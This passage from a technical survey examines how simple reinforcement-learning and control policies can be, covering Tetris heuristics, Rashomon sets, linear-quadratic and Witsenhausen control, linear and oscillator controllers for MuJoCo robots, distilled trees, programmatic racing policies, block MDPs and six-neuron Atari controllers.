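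But each step backwards can bring in new variables. If the goal depends on one variable, which depends on three others, each of which depends on three more, then all 20 variables can matter within three steps. Boutilier and colleagues warn that a compact description does not by itself guarantee an effective solution. The tasks of Allender and colleagues are an extreme case. Each variable depends on a fixed number of others, yet under their assumption no small circuit performs well.

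A compact policy is guaranteed only if few variables can affect the reward, directly or through other variables. If there are m such variables, all yes-or-no, the best action depends on those m alone, so a tree with 2ᵐ leaves is enough, however many other variables the task has. This condition would not simplify the coffee robot's task, because its user cares about coffee, mail and tidiness alike. That task has a short tree because the robot can ignore tidiness while there is coffee to deliver. Boutilier and colleagues use the term "nonuniform abstraction" for ignoring a variable in some states but not in others. It is hard to tell from a task's description alone how much nonuniform abstraction the best policy will allow.

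### Why most moves in Tetris are easy

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high, and the player chooses where each piece lands. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when the next piece has no room. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, put the number of states at 7 × 2²⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁶⁰. Yet Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player, wrote a good policy by trial and error that gives each possible placement this score:

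`-4*holes - wells - row_transitions - column_transitions - landing_height + eroded_cells`

The policy takes the placement with the highest score. Holes are empty squares with something on top of them, wells are narrow gaps, and transitions are changes between full and empty squares along a row or column. The last term rewards placements that complete rows. This policy cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. Later programs added a few features, tuned the weights automatically and reached 51 million.

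Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, explain why such a short rule can do well: in most positions, a player can choose well without knowing good weights at all. They attribute this to three conditions, which Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, defines for any choice between two options that a weighted sum could settle:

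- **Simple dominance:** one option is better on at least one feature and worse on none. A player needs to know only the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of that feature is good or bad.
- **Cumulative dominance:** one option is ahead, or at least level, at every stage of a running total that starts with the most important feature. For example, 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins are worth more than 3, 5 and 1 of the same coins, because 6 > 3, 10 > 8 and 12 > 9. A player needs the signs and the order of the weights, but not their sizes.
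- **Noncompensation:** the most important feature on which the options differ gives the same answer as the full sum. This always holds for yes-or-no features if each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125.

A piece in Tetris has a median of 17 possible placements. Removing the placements ruled out by simple dominance reduces the median to 3, and cumulative dominance reduces it to 1. So in at least half of positions, the signs and order of the weights are enough to determine the move. This filtering also reduces the work for a person, who would otherwise have to calculate six features for each of 17 placements.

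Şimşek also measured how common these conditions are outside games, using 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and sport. On average, simple dominance settled 25% of the comparisons between two items, cumulative dominance settled 58%, and the first differing feature agreed with the full weighted sum in 83%. These rates varied widely across datasets. Simple dominance, for example, settled almost no comparisons in some datasets and 91% in another.

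Dominance helps only a player who knows which features are good and which are bad. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a program can learn these signs before it learns the features' weights. Their program simulates several continuations of each placement, picks the placement with the best results, and counts how often each feature is higher or lower in that placement than in the alternatives. When the difference is statistically significant, it fixes that feature's sign, and once all eight signs are fixed, it starts adjusting the weights. On a 10 × 10 board, this program soon played almost as well as one that had the correct signs from the start. Programs that learned signs and weights together were still far behind after 400 rounds of learning.

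People designed the features, and the quality of the features matters more than their number. An early program with 21 features, mostly column heights and the differences between them, cleared about 2,800 rows. Dellacherie's program cleared far more with six, though the two played under slightly different rules. Whether a short policy works also depends on how the game awards points. Algorta and Şimşek expect a linear score to be a poor choice in versions of Tetris that give extra points for clearing four rows at once, because the player then has to prepare a deep well and wait for the right piece.

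Tetris is hard to play perfectly even though its individual moves are easy. *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* considers a player who knows the whole sequence of p pieces in advance and wants to place as many as possible before the game ends. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee placing a number of pieces within a factor of p¹⁻ᵋ of the maximum, for any ε above 0. This result applies to worst-case boards and sequences, whereas Dellacherie's rule only has to handle random pieces.

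### Noise and the number of good models

Cynthia Rudin, who coauthored the maze theorem, has also argued for simple models on much broader grounds. Her argument comes from prediction, where a model assigns labels to cases, such as whether a patient will fall ill within a year. The "Rashomon set" contains every model in a class whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error in that class. She argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

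*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set of near-best models is often large. Random errors in the labels make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases. The variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the model appears wrong in 26% of cases and the variance rises to about 0.19. Models then do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger fraction of the models are close to the best.

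Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise and support the later ones with theory and experiments. On four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise to the labels. On 19 datasets, simpler classes contained a larger fraction of good models. Their main results assume two possible labels, cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an analyst who responds to poor results by simplifying.

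A large set of good models could still consist entirely of complicated ones, so the argument needs another step. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin takes this step from earlier work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr. Models are treated as points in a space where nearby points make similar predictions. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a ball, and every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then the ball contains a simple model. Rudin therefore requires enough noise to make many models equally good, and a simple class that can approximate the complicated one well.

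The argument shows that a simple model exists, but not how to find it. Finding one can require a better algorithm, and Rudin criticises the statistician Leo Breiman for judging all decision trees by the results of CART, an early method that does not search for the best tree. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, not just linear formulas. When Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than a weighted sum. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as image recognition and language, where large neural networks dominate.

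### From prediction to control

Control breaks some of these assumptions. A policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so the cases are not independent, and small errors can add up. An accuracy of 99% is excellent for a classifier, but a policy that copies an expert with that accuracy has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. Randomness also enters in a different place, through the results of actions. A gust of wind makes an action's result uncertain, but each state can still have exactly one best action, so a noisy environment doesn't necessarily make many policies equally good.

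However, a task can have many good policies even without noise. Suppose an agent has to go ten squares right and ten squares up across open ground. On 100 of the squares, either direction is optimal, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ optimal policies. Most of them switch direction in no particular pattern, but one is "go right until you are below the goal, then go up". The maze proof uses the same freedom to replace an arbitrary shortest path with one that runs through corners.

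Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for a Rashomon set among policies for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy, each from a different random starting point. To compare the networks' behaviour exactly, they used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Yet the networks differed in which inputs affected their outputs most. The second most influential input was the fuel level in some networks and the taxi's horizontal position in others.

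Gross and colleagues took five of the policies that had behaved identically and tested them on longer tasks, with more jobs. With seven jobs, one policy always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two always failed. With nine jobs, all five always failed. Policies that perform equally well on one task can therefore differ widely on a similar one, and a simple policy chosen for its score on the original task could also fail when the task changes.

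This experiment does not show that a simple taxi policy exists. Gross and colleagues require members of a Rashomon set to behave identically, whereas Semenova and colleagues require only similar performance. The 82 networks therefore all compute the same policy on the states that matter for the five jobs, and their number doesn't show how short a description of that policy could be. To support Rudin's argument, an experiment would have to find many policies that behave differently but score about equally well, and a simple class of policies that comes close to them in reward.

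Rudin's second condition can fail in control. In Dong and colleagues' digit-shifting task, for example, no simple piecewise linear policy is near-optimal when the horizon is long, no matter how many other policies are.

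## How simple can controllers for balancing and walking be?

A controller that balances a pole can consist of two numbers, and some simulated robots run well under controllers with about a hundred. Control theorists have proved that a very simple rule is the best possible for balancing under certain conditions. There is no such proof for walking, where the evidence comes from researchers who kept finding simpler controllers for tasks that large neural networks had already solved.

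### One matrix for balancing

In linear-quadratic control, the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. The best policy is u = −Kx, where x is the state, u is the action and K is a fixed matrix. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) explain in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that this holds under mild conditions even with random noise, and that a computer can calculate K from the dynamics and the costs.

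Suppose a pole's tilt x doubles at every step unless the controller applies a correction u, so the next tilt is 2x + u, and each step incurs a penalty of x² + u². If the total future penalty from tilt x is px² for some number p, the controller should choose the u that minimises x² + u² + p(2x + u)². This expression is quadratic in u, and its minimum is at u = −2px/(1 + p), which is linear in x. Substituting this u gives another multiple of x², which matches the assumed px² if p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p). The positive solution is p ≈ 4.236, so the best rule is u ≈ −1.618x.

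| Rule | Next tilt | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1.2x | 0.8x | 6.78 |
| u = −1.618x | 0.382x | 4.24 |
| u = −2x | 0 | 5.00 |

The last rule removes the tilt in one step but uses too much effort. Random pushes would make every rule perform worse without changing which one is best. With more variables, K has one number for each pair of a state variable and a motor.

A real pendulum is close to linear only near the upright position. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose short programs while a numerical search tuned their constants. One program swings a hanging pendulum up and balances it, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. With clearer variable names, it reads:

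```
if abs(tilt) > pi / 6.512:
    push = sign(speed)
else:
    push = -9.437 * sin(tilt) - 2.746 * speed
```

When the pendulum is far from upright, the program pushes it in the direction it is already moving, like the MountainCar policy. Within about 28 degrees of upright, sin(tilt) is almost equal to the tilt, so the rule is nearly u = −Kx with K = (9.437, 2.746). From random starting positions, the program kept the pendulum within 0.5 radians of upright for an average of 591 steps out of 1,000. The remaining steps include the time spent swinging up.

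### When two controllers know different things

The linear-quadratic theorem assumes a single controller. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen kept the linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-shaped noise, but used two controllers with different information. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) describes the problem. The first controller, the mover, sees a random number X₀ exactly and shifts it to a new value X₁, at a cost of k² times the square of the shift. The second, the guesser, sees X₁ only through noise and must guess it, at a cost equal to the square of the error.

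If X₀ has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k² is 0.04, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the mover shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. If X₀ is 3.2, for example, the mover's cost is 0.04 × 1.8², or about 0.13. The guesser might then see 5.7 and can safely guess 5, because noise of this size almost never makes 5 look like −5. This strategy's average cost is 0.40, less than half that of the best linear pair.

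If the guesser could also see X₀, the mover could leave the number alone and the guesser would know X₁ exactly, so linear rules would again be optimal. The two problems differ only in what the guesser knows. When the guesser has less information, the mover's action also serves as a message, and rounding the number to one of two widely separated values makes that message readable despite the noise.

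According to *Joint Communication and Control* (2024), the best rules are hard to find because this information structure makes the optimisation non-convex. A search that improves a rule in small steps can get stuck at one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, October 2026) determines exactly when linear rules are optimal. For each spread of X₀ there is a critical value of k. At or above it, when shifting is heavily penalized, the best pair of rules is linear and essentially unique. Below it, every optimal rule for the mover is nonlinear, and none is definable in an "o-minimal" language. In such a language, a formula about one variable can pick out only finitely many points and intervals, so it cannot describe a pattern that keeps changing forever. One such language includes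 arithmetic, comparisons and exponentials, which are enough to write down an ordinary feed-forward neural network, so no such network can be exactly optimal below the critical value. Lu and Li also show that, in this range, the ratio of the mover's output to its input never settles down as the input grows.

The theorem applies only to exactly optimal rules, and it leaves open whether a language with loops or with sine waves of unlimited range could express one. The two-point rule fits on one line and beats every linear rule in the example above. *Joint Communication and Control* cites a proof that rules with finitely many steps can come as close to the optimum as desired.

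### Linear policies for simulated robots

Walking is far from linear because feet hit and leave the ground, so the linear-quadratic theorem does not apply. Researchers usually study it with a standard set of bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, Swimmer is a chain of three links, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional human figure. The reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also receive a bonus for every time step on which they have not fallen.

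Deep reinforcement learning solved these tasks with networks of thousands of weights or more. Then Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues showed in 2017 that linear policies could compete, and Mania and colleagues found such policies with a very simple search. The search starts with a matrix of zeros. It adds a small random matrix and runs the robot, then subtracts the same matrix instead and runs the robot again. After repeating this for many random matrices, it shifts the policy towards the changes that did better.

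HalfCheetah has 17 observed variables and six motors, so its linear policy has 102 weights. The best one scored 6,722. The best linear policies for Walker2d and Humanoid scored 11,389 and 11,600, higher than any other results Mania and colleagues had seen. On Hopper and Walker2d, linear policies did slightly better than soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep learning algorithm, for the same amount of training. But on HalfCheetah, the linear policy averaged 5,024 after ten million steps of training, against about 11,500 for SAC. Mania and colleagues' conclusion that linear policies are "perfectly adequate" for these tasks is therefore too strong for HalfCheetah.

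Many of the networks that solve these tasks consist of linear policies, each applying to a different region of states. In a network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, each combination of active units produces one linear map from state to action. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) counted the boundaries between these regions along the path that a trained HalfCheetah takes. Training increased the number by only about 50%, so learning to run did not depend on dividing the states along that path much more finely. But the untrained networks already had many regions, so the result does not show that one or two would be enough.

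### Walking without watching

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that depends only on time, not on the robot's state. Each joint follows a sine wave whose height, offset and timing come from a search. All joints share two frequencies, one for each half of the wave. An engineer could therefore compute every target angle before the robot starts to move.

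The Swimmer policy is the simplest. Its two joints follow these targets, where t is the time in seconds:

- **Joint 1:** sin(2π × 0.62t)
- **Joint 2:** sin(2π × (0.62t + 0.95))

Both joints complete a cycle every 1.6 seconds, and joint 2 lags by a twentieth of a cycle, or about 0.08 seconds. The score is negative with all joints in phase and 356 with the lag, compared with 240 for SAC. On the other bodies, the oscillators scored well below SAC, though they had about 27,000 times fewer parameters on average.

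The policy still relies on some sensing, because a standard low-level controller measures each joint when turning its target angle into a torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

Because the oscillators ignore the robot's state, faulty sensors did not affect them, while the neural policies got much worse. The serious drawback is that random pushes did harm the oscillators, which also cannot recover from a fall. On a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, the oscillators produced a walking speed of 0.36 metres per second and SAC's policy only 0.04, although SAC had been faster in simulation. This is weak evidence against networks in general, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual technique of varying the simulation during training. In their noise test, a network trained with noise on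 one sensor learned to ignore that sensor.

### Features written by a language model

The newest approach falls between a plain linear map and an oscillator. For *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write 14 short formulas, or features, for each body. HalfCheetah's features include its height, pitch and forward speed, the sum of the joint angles in each leg, and two clock signals. The search method of Mania and colleagues then fits a matrix that turns the features into torques. HalfCheetah has six motors, so its matrix has 84 weights.

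In the table below, the first three columns of scores come from Raffin and colleagues, who trained every method for one million steps. The fourth column gives the scores of the best linear policies from Mania and colleagues, and the last gives the median scores from Ahmed and colleagues. The scores in the last two columns come from different training budgets and sometimes different versions of the tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

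| Task | Neural network (SAC) | Linear policy | Oscillators | Linear policy, best found | *Code to Control* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 267 | 356 | 365 | 321 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 6,722 | 3,959 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 3,909 | 1,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 11,389 | 1,389 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 5,146 | 1,004 |
| Humanoid | – | – | – | 11,600 | 473 |

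A positive score does not always mean that the robot walks. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant earn one point for each time step without a fall, so a robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 time steps collects about 1,000 points. Ahmed and colleagues report that their Hopper moved only 1.46 metres in an episode and their Walker2d 3.12 metres. Their score for Ant, and the oscillators' scores for Ant and Hopper, are also too low for the robots to have moved far forward if they stayed upright throughout.

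Humanoid shows most clearly that a controller can earn return without walking. The controller from *Code to Control* has a return of 473, but its median displacement is −0.44 metres, so it typically ended slightly behind its starting point. It earned 512 points for staying upright and lost about 39 on everything else. Mania and colleagues report a bonus of five points per step for staying upright in this task. At that rate, 512 points correspond to about 102 steps, so the body probably fell about a tenth of the way through the 1,000-step episode. Their linear policy scored 11,600, of which at most 5,000 can come from staying upright, so most of its score came from moving.

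HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus. The controller from *Code to Control* moved HalfCheetah 212.55 metres in 1,000 steps, at an average of 4.25 metres per second. It relied on different information than the oscillators did, giving small weights to the clock signals and its largest weights mainly to features that describe the body's current state. HalfCheetah can therefore run under at least two kinds of short controller, one that follows a fixed rhythm and one that mostly reacts to the body's state.

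### Small copies of large policies

Direct searches for a high score produced the linear policies and oscillators, but Kohler and colleagues used distillation to produce their roughly 40,000 small policies. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole and MountainCar, 5,000 for MuJoCo bodies and 400 for Atari games presented as lists of objects.

On classic control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the network they copied. On MuJoCo and Atari, they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. Kohler and colleagues still found relatively simple policies that reached their thresholds for HalfCheetah and Pong, but none for the Atari game Seaquest, whose observations have 180 variables.

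No type of policy was best everywhere. Small neural networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari. The best balance of score and simplicity came from a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. An engineer who tried only trees, or only networks, would conclude that some tasks are harder to solve with a transparent controller than they are.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. Before pruning, the trees roughly matched the networks on MountainCar, cart-pole and Swimmer. On LunarLander, the tree scored 233 points and the network 149. On two walking tasks, the trees scored about half as much as the networks: 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah, and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d.

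In HalfCheetah, how simple a controller can be depends heavily on the representation language. A tree with a thousand leaves scored lower than the best linear policy, which has 102 weights. Each leaf of an ordinary tree outputs fixed torques, so the tree needs many leaves to approximate a torque that changes smoothly with the state. The scores come from different versions of the task, but the difference in size is large enough to support this conclusion.

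The most successful of the pruning methods counts how often the policy uses each part of the tree, removes the parts it uses least, and keeps a cut only if the score stays high enough. It reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without hurting its performance. On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the score did not fall steadily as the tree shrank:

| Leaves | Average score |
|---|---|
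| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The task counts as solved at 200 points, which the tree with 32 leaves reached but the one with 116 did not. Scores varied widely between episodes (standard deviations of around 90 to 165), so chance may explain part of the recovery. Still, anyone who had stopped cutting at 116 leaves would have overestimated how large a good tree needs to be.

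### What a failed search proves

As with the cart-pole trees of Silva and colleagues, a failed search may reflect the method more than the task. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) show this with TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They looked for programs that control a car's steering and acceleration using 29 sensors. Their full method has three parts:

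- **An outline:** the researchers specify that the program should switch between PID controllers, a standard type that reacts to the current error, the recent total error and the latest change in the measurement.
- **A teacher:** the search looks for programs that act like a trained neural network.
- **Extra examples:** when a candidate program drives the car into situations that the network never reached, the search asks the network what it would do there.

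| Search method | Lap time on an easier track | Lap time on a harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, for comparison | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| No teacher | 2:07 | None found |
| No extra examples | None found | None found |
| No outline | None found | None found |

"None found" means twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. The full policy language still contained the programs that succeeded with the outline, because the outline only narrows the language. A researcher who had searched without the outline might have concluded that racing requires a neural network.

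The acceleration program that the full method found uses two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The formula for reaching the target has three constants. On the easier track, programs with no "if" were only 0.04 seconds per lap slower.

Verma and colleagues also reported that their programs could finish races on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the networks crashed because they drove faster, so they trained new ones with a reward that put less weight on speed. Of the networks that learned the easier track, 76% and 69% could finish races on the two related test tracks, and all the networks that learned the harder track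 could finish on both of its test tracks. The original difference therefore came largely from cautious driving, which a network can also learn. Only 13 of the 30 networks trained on the easier track learned to complete it. Since the other 17 failed on a track that networks can learn, a failed search for a program should not be taken as evidence that no suitable program exists.

In the walking experiments, too, the search sometimes missed good linear policies that existed. The basic search of Mania and colleagues found one for Humanoid only after they rescaled every observed variable to a common range, although rescaling only changes the size of the weights and adds a constant to each motor's output. The best linear policy for Walker2d scored 11,389, whereas Raffin and colleagues got 444 with the same search method after one million steps. Much of the difference is due to the length of training,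 since the search in the original experiments had reached only 894 after one million steps. Even with long training, it succeeded from only about 20% of random starting points on Walker2d.

Choosing the form of a policy and choosing its constants are also separate problems. When Bosio and colleagues let the language model pick the constants in its own programs, the best controller for a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, scored 34. With a numerical search for the constants, the score rose to 153.

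Trees and programs are harder to search than networks because their output changes in jumps. A slight change to a network's weight slightly changes its actions, so a training algorithm can calculate which direction is better. In a tree, slightly changing a threshold usually has no effect, but occasionally it reverses an action. Silva and colleagues avoid this problem with soft trees, which use graded tests. Kohler and colleagues cite a comparison with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A short, good program could still exist for every task in this section, because that result only concerns how hard programs are to find.

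Copying a teacher can also miss good walking policies, as it missed good trees on Frozen Lake. Kohler and colleagues fitted the linear map that best matches a network, while Mania and colleagues searched for the linear map that earns the most reward. That map may use a gait the network never uses.

### What the weights let a reader predict

For the pole at the start of this section, a reader can use the rule to predict the tilt as well as the next action. Substituting u = −1.618x into the dynamics gives a next tilt of 0.382x, so the tilt shrinks by 62% at every step, wherever it starts. The reader can work this out because the pole, like the controller, has a short description.

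A reader of HalfCheetah's 102 weights has no such description of the body. The reader can work out the torques in any state with 17 multiplications per motor, and can say exactly how much a torque would change if one joint were moving faster, but cannot tell from the weights whether the robot will run or fall over. Mania and colleagues found linear policies for Humanoid that hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. Humanoid has 376 observed variables and 17 motors, so each policy is a table of 6,392 weights, and the practical way to find out which gait a table produces is to run it.

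Individual weights can also be misleading because a joint's angle and speed vary together in a regular pattern during a stride, so a large weight on one can partly cancel a large weight on the other. Features with a physical meaning make this easier to follow but don't remove the problem. *Code to Control* still computes each torque as a sum of 14 terms, and it lists the features for HalfCheetah without the fitted weights. Its instructions to the language model also encourage proposing many features because a useless one "costs nothing", which is true for the search but not for a person who has to read every term.

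Short code with familiar words can be even more misleading. All five programs that Bosio and colleagues publish are under 35 lines. The one for a running cheetah takes 17 inputs. According to its first comment, the first eight are positions and the other nine are velocities. But the code labels inputs four to six `vel` and inputs seven to nine `ang_vel`, so by that comment five of these six "velocities" are positions. A reader who trusted the names could follow the arithmetic but would misunderstand what the program responds to. In the program for catching a ball in a cup, one condition is always true because it tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071.

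A short policy allows proofs about every possible input. For the acceleration program in TORCS, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, although the simulator limits it to a much narrower range. Both proofs cover only the command, and whether the car stays on the track also depends on the steering program and the car's physics.

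## Do high-dimensional observations rule out a readable policy?

An image with thousands of pixels does not rule out a readable policy, because the best action may depend on only a few facts that the image shows. The simulated robots and race cars in the previous section had sensors that reported named quantities such as angles and speeds. A controller that works from a camera usually needs a decoder to extract such quantities from the pixels first, and the decoder is typically a neural network that nobody can read.

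### Thousands of pixels, a handful of variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a video of a swinging pendulum. Each frame has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. The pendulum's state is only two numbers, its angle and angular velocity. As in MountainCar, a single image leaves out the velocity, so Chen and colleagues give their network two frames at a time.

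Balancing a pole on a cart takes four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A controller can choose each push from a single weighted sum of these numbers. Qian and colleagues distilled one cart-pole network into a sum with a weight of 38.7 on the pole's angle and less than 6 on each of the other three numbers. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) started from images of the cart instead, training one network to estimate the four numbers and another to choose a push based on them. This controller earned the maximum reward with only 500 images labelled with the correct numbers.

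A decision can also depend on less than the full state. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe states through yes-or-no questions. A question is decision-relevant if an agent without the answer would confuse states that require different actions. In their example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns 1 point for each step it starts at position 1 or 3. The question "is the position even?" is enough for optimal play, since the agent should stay on odd positions and move off even ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, its average total is 9.5. The question "is the position divisible by 3?" has the same answer for positions 1, 2 and 4, so the agent leaves position 1 when it should stay, and its average falls to 9.1.

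Raman and colleagues also bound how much an agent can lose when questions are left out. Let ε be the largest difference in any action's value between two states with the same answers. The agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with an optimal policy. In the ring, ε is 0 for the question about even positions, so the agent loses nothing. The guarantee is weak for long tasks, because at γ = 0.99 it allows a loss of 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

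### When every image reveals the hidden state

The standard model of a task with complicated observations and simple workings is the block MDP. It has m hidden states, and each one can produce many observations, but no observation can come from two hidden states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it through a map ψ from observations to hidden states. The reward and the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the action and on ψ(x), the hidden state that produced the current observation x.

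Suppose a robot moves between ten rooms and receives a photograph of the room it is in. The light and camera angle vary, so it never receives the same photograph twice, but every photograph identifies one room. The robot's actions lead to the same future rewards whichever photograph of the kitchen it receives, so the same action is best for all of them. An optimal policy therefore needs only a decoder that identifies the room and a ten-row table that lists the best action for each room. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) states the general rule that the true decoder followed by the best policy for the hidden states is an optimal policy for the observations.

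The table is short only if there are few hidden states. If each photograph shows a Tetris board, the table has more than 10⁶⁰ rows, and a short policy has to use some other structure, such as Dellacherie's six features. The policy also needs memory if a single observation does not reveal the hidden state.

Even a ten-row table describes only part of the controller. The decoder could choose every action itself by outputting "turn left" or "turn right", leaving a policy that says only "do what the decoder outputs". That is no more transparent than writing the whole policy as `policy.predict`. Separating perception from decision makes a controller more transparent only if the decoder's outputs mean something to the reader apart from the action they lead to, and the reader has reason to trust them.

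### Short policies that are slow to learn

A task can have a short policy that a learning program cannot find in a reasonable time. For block MDPs with few hidden states, however, *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) gives a method that learns the decoder from experience. Under certain conditions, the amount of experience it needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of steps and the complexity of the possible decoders, but does not depend directly on the number of different observations.

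In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) asked whether this extends to tasks with many hidden states but some other simple structure. It does not for most of the structures theorists have studied. Their counterexample has N trees, each with N numbered leaves. The agent starts at the root of a random tree and earns a reward only if it reaches the leaf whose number matches the tree's. It knows all these rules, but the tree numbers it sees are shifted by an unknown amount.

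If the shift is 5, the agent sees tree 37 as tree 42 and should go to leaf 37. The optimal policy fits on one line: subtract the shift from the number you see and go to the leaf with the resulting number, wrapping around from the last number to the first. But each failed attempt rules out only one possible shift, so with 1,024 trees, an agent would need about 500 attempts on average to find the right one. Amortila and colleagues prove that the number of attempts any learning method needs grows at least in proportion to N/log N, even though the policy stays the same length as N grows.

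The difficulty disappears if someone reveals the hidden states after each training attempt. In the tree task, learning the true number of one tree reveals the shift. Amortila and colleagues prove that, with this help, any method that learns well from hidden states can be converted into one that learns from observations, provided the correct decoder is among the candidates. After training, the agent must still work from observations alone. Simulators can often provide this help because they store the true state.

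Learning can also be feasible without such help. One sufficient condition is that, for some moderate number C, a single fixed distribution gives every hidden state at least 1/C of the probability that any one move gives it. This limits how many different places the agent's moves can lead to. Tasks with few hidden states always satisfy this condition. These results all concern how much experience a program needs, so none of them shows that a task lacks a readable policy.

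### Atari with six neurons

In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) tested how small the decision part of a controller can be when a separate program processes the image. This program, the compressor, stores a collection of image patterns. It finds the pattern closest to the current screen, subtracts it, and repeats this on what is left. If too much of the image remains, the remainder can be added to the collection as a new pattern. The compressor then outputs a list of 0s and 1s recording which patterns it used.

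The controller that receives this list has a single layer, with one neuron for each of the 6 to 18 available actions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the list, a constant and all the neurons' previous outputs. An average run ended with 30 to 50 patterns. With 40 patterns, a six-neuron controller has 6 × (40 + 6 + 1) = 282 weights. The largest controllers had about 3,000 connections, while the networks in the comparison had between 436,000 and 906,000.

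Cuccu and colleagues compared their scores with those of HyperNEAT and OpenAI ES, two methods that also train networks by evolution. The table shows six of the ten games:

| Game | Neurons | Tiny controller | HyperNEAT | OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 8 | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 |
| Qbert | 6 | 1,250 | 695 | 147.5 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 830 | 1,251 | 678.5 |
| Time Pilot | 10 | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 |
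| Seaquest | 18 | 320 | 716 | 1,390 |
| Demon Attack | 6 | 325 | 3,590 | 1,166.5 |

The tiny controllers beat both methods in three of the ten games, scored between them in two and lost to both in five. Cuccu and colleagues think Demon Attack and Seaquest are too complex for such small networks to learn easily. But they stopped every game after 200 actions, or about 17 seconds of play, and trained for only two to three hours on one machine. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that these games need larger controllers.

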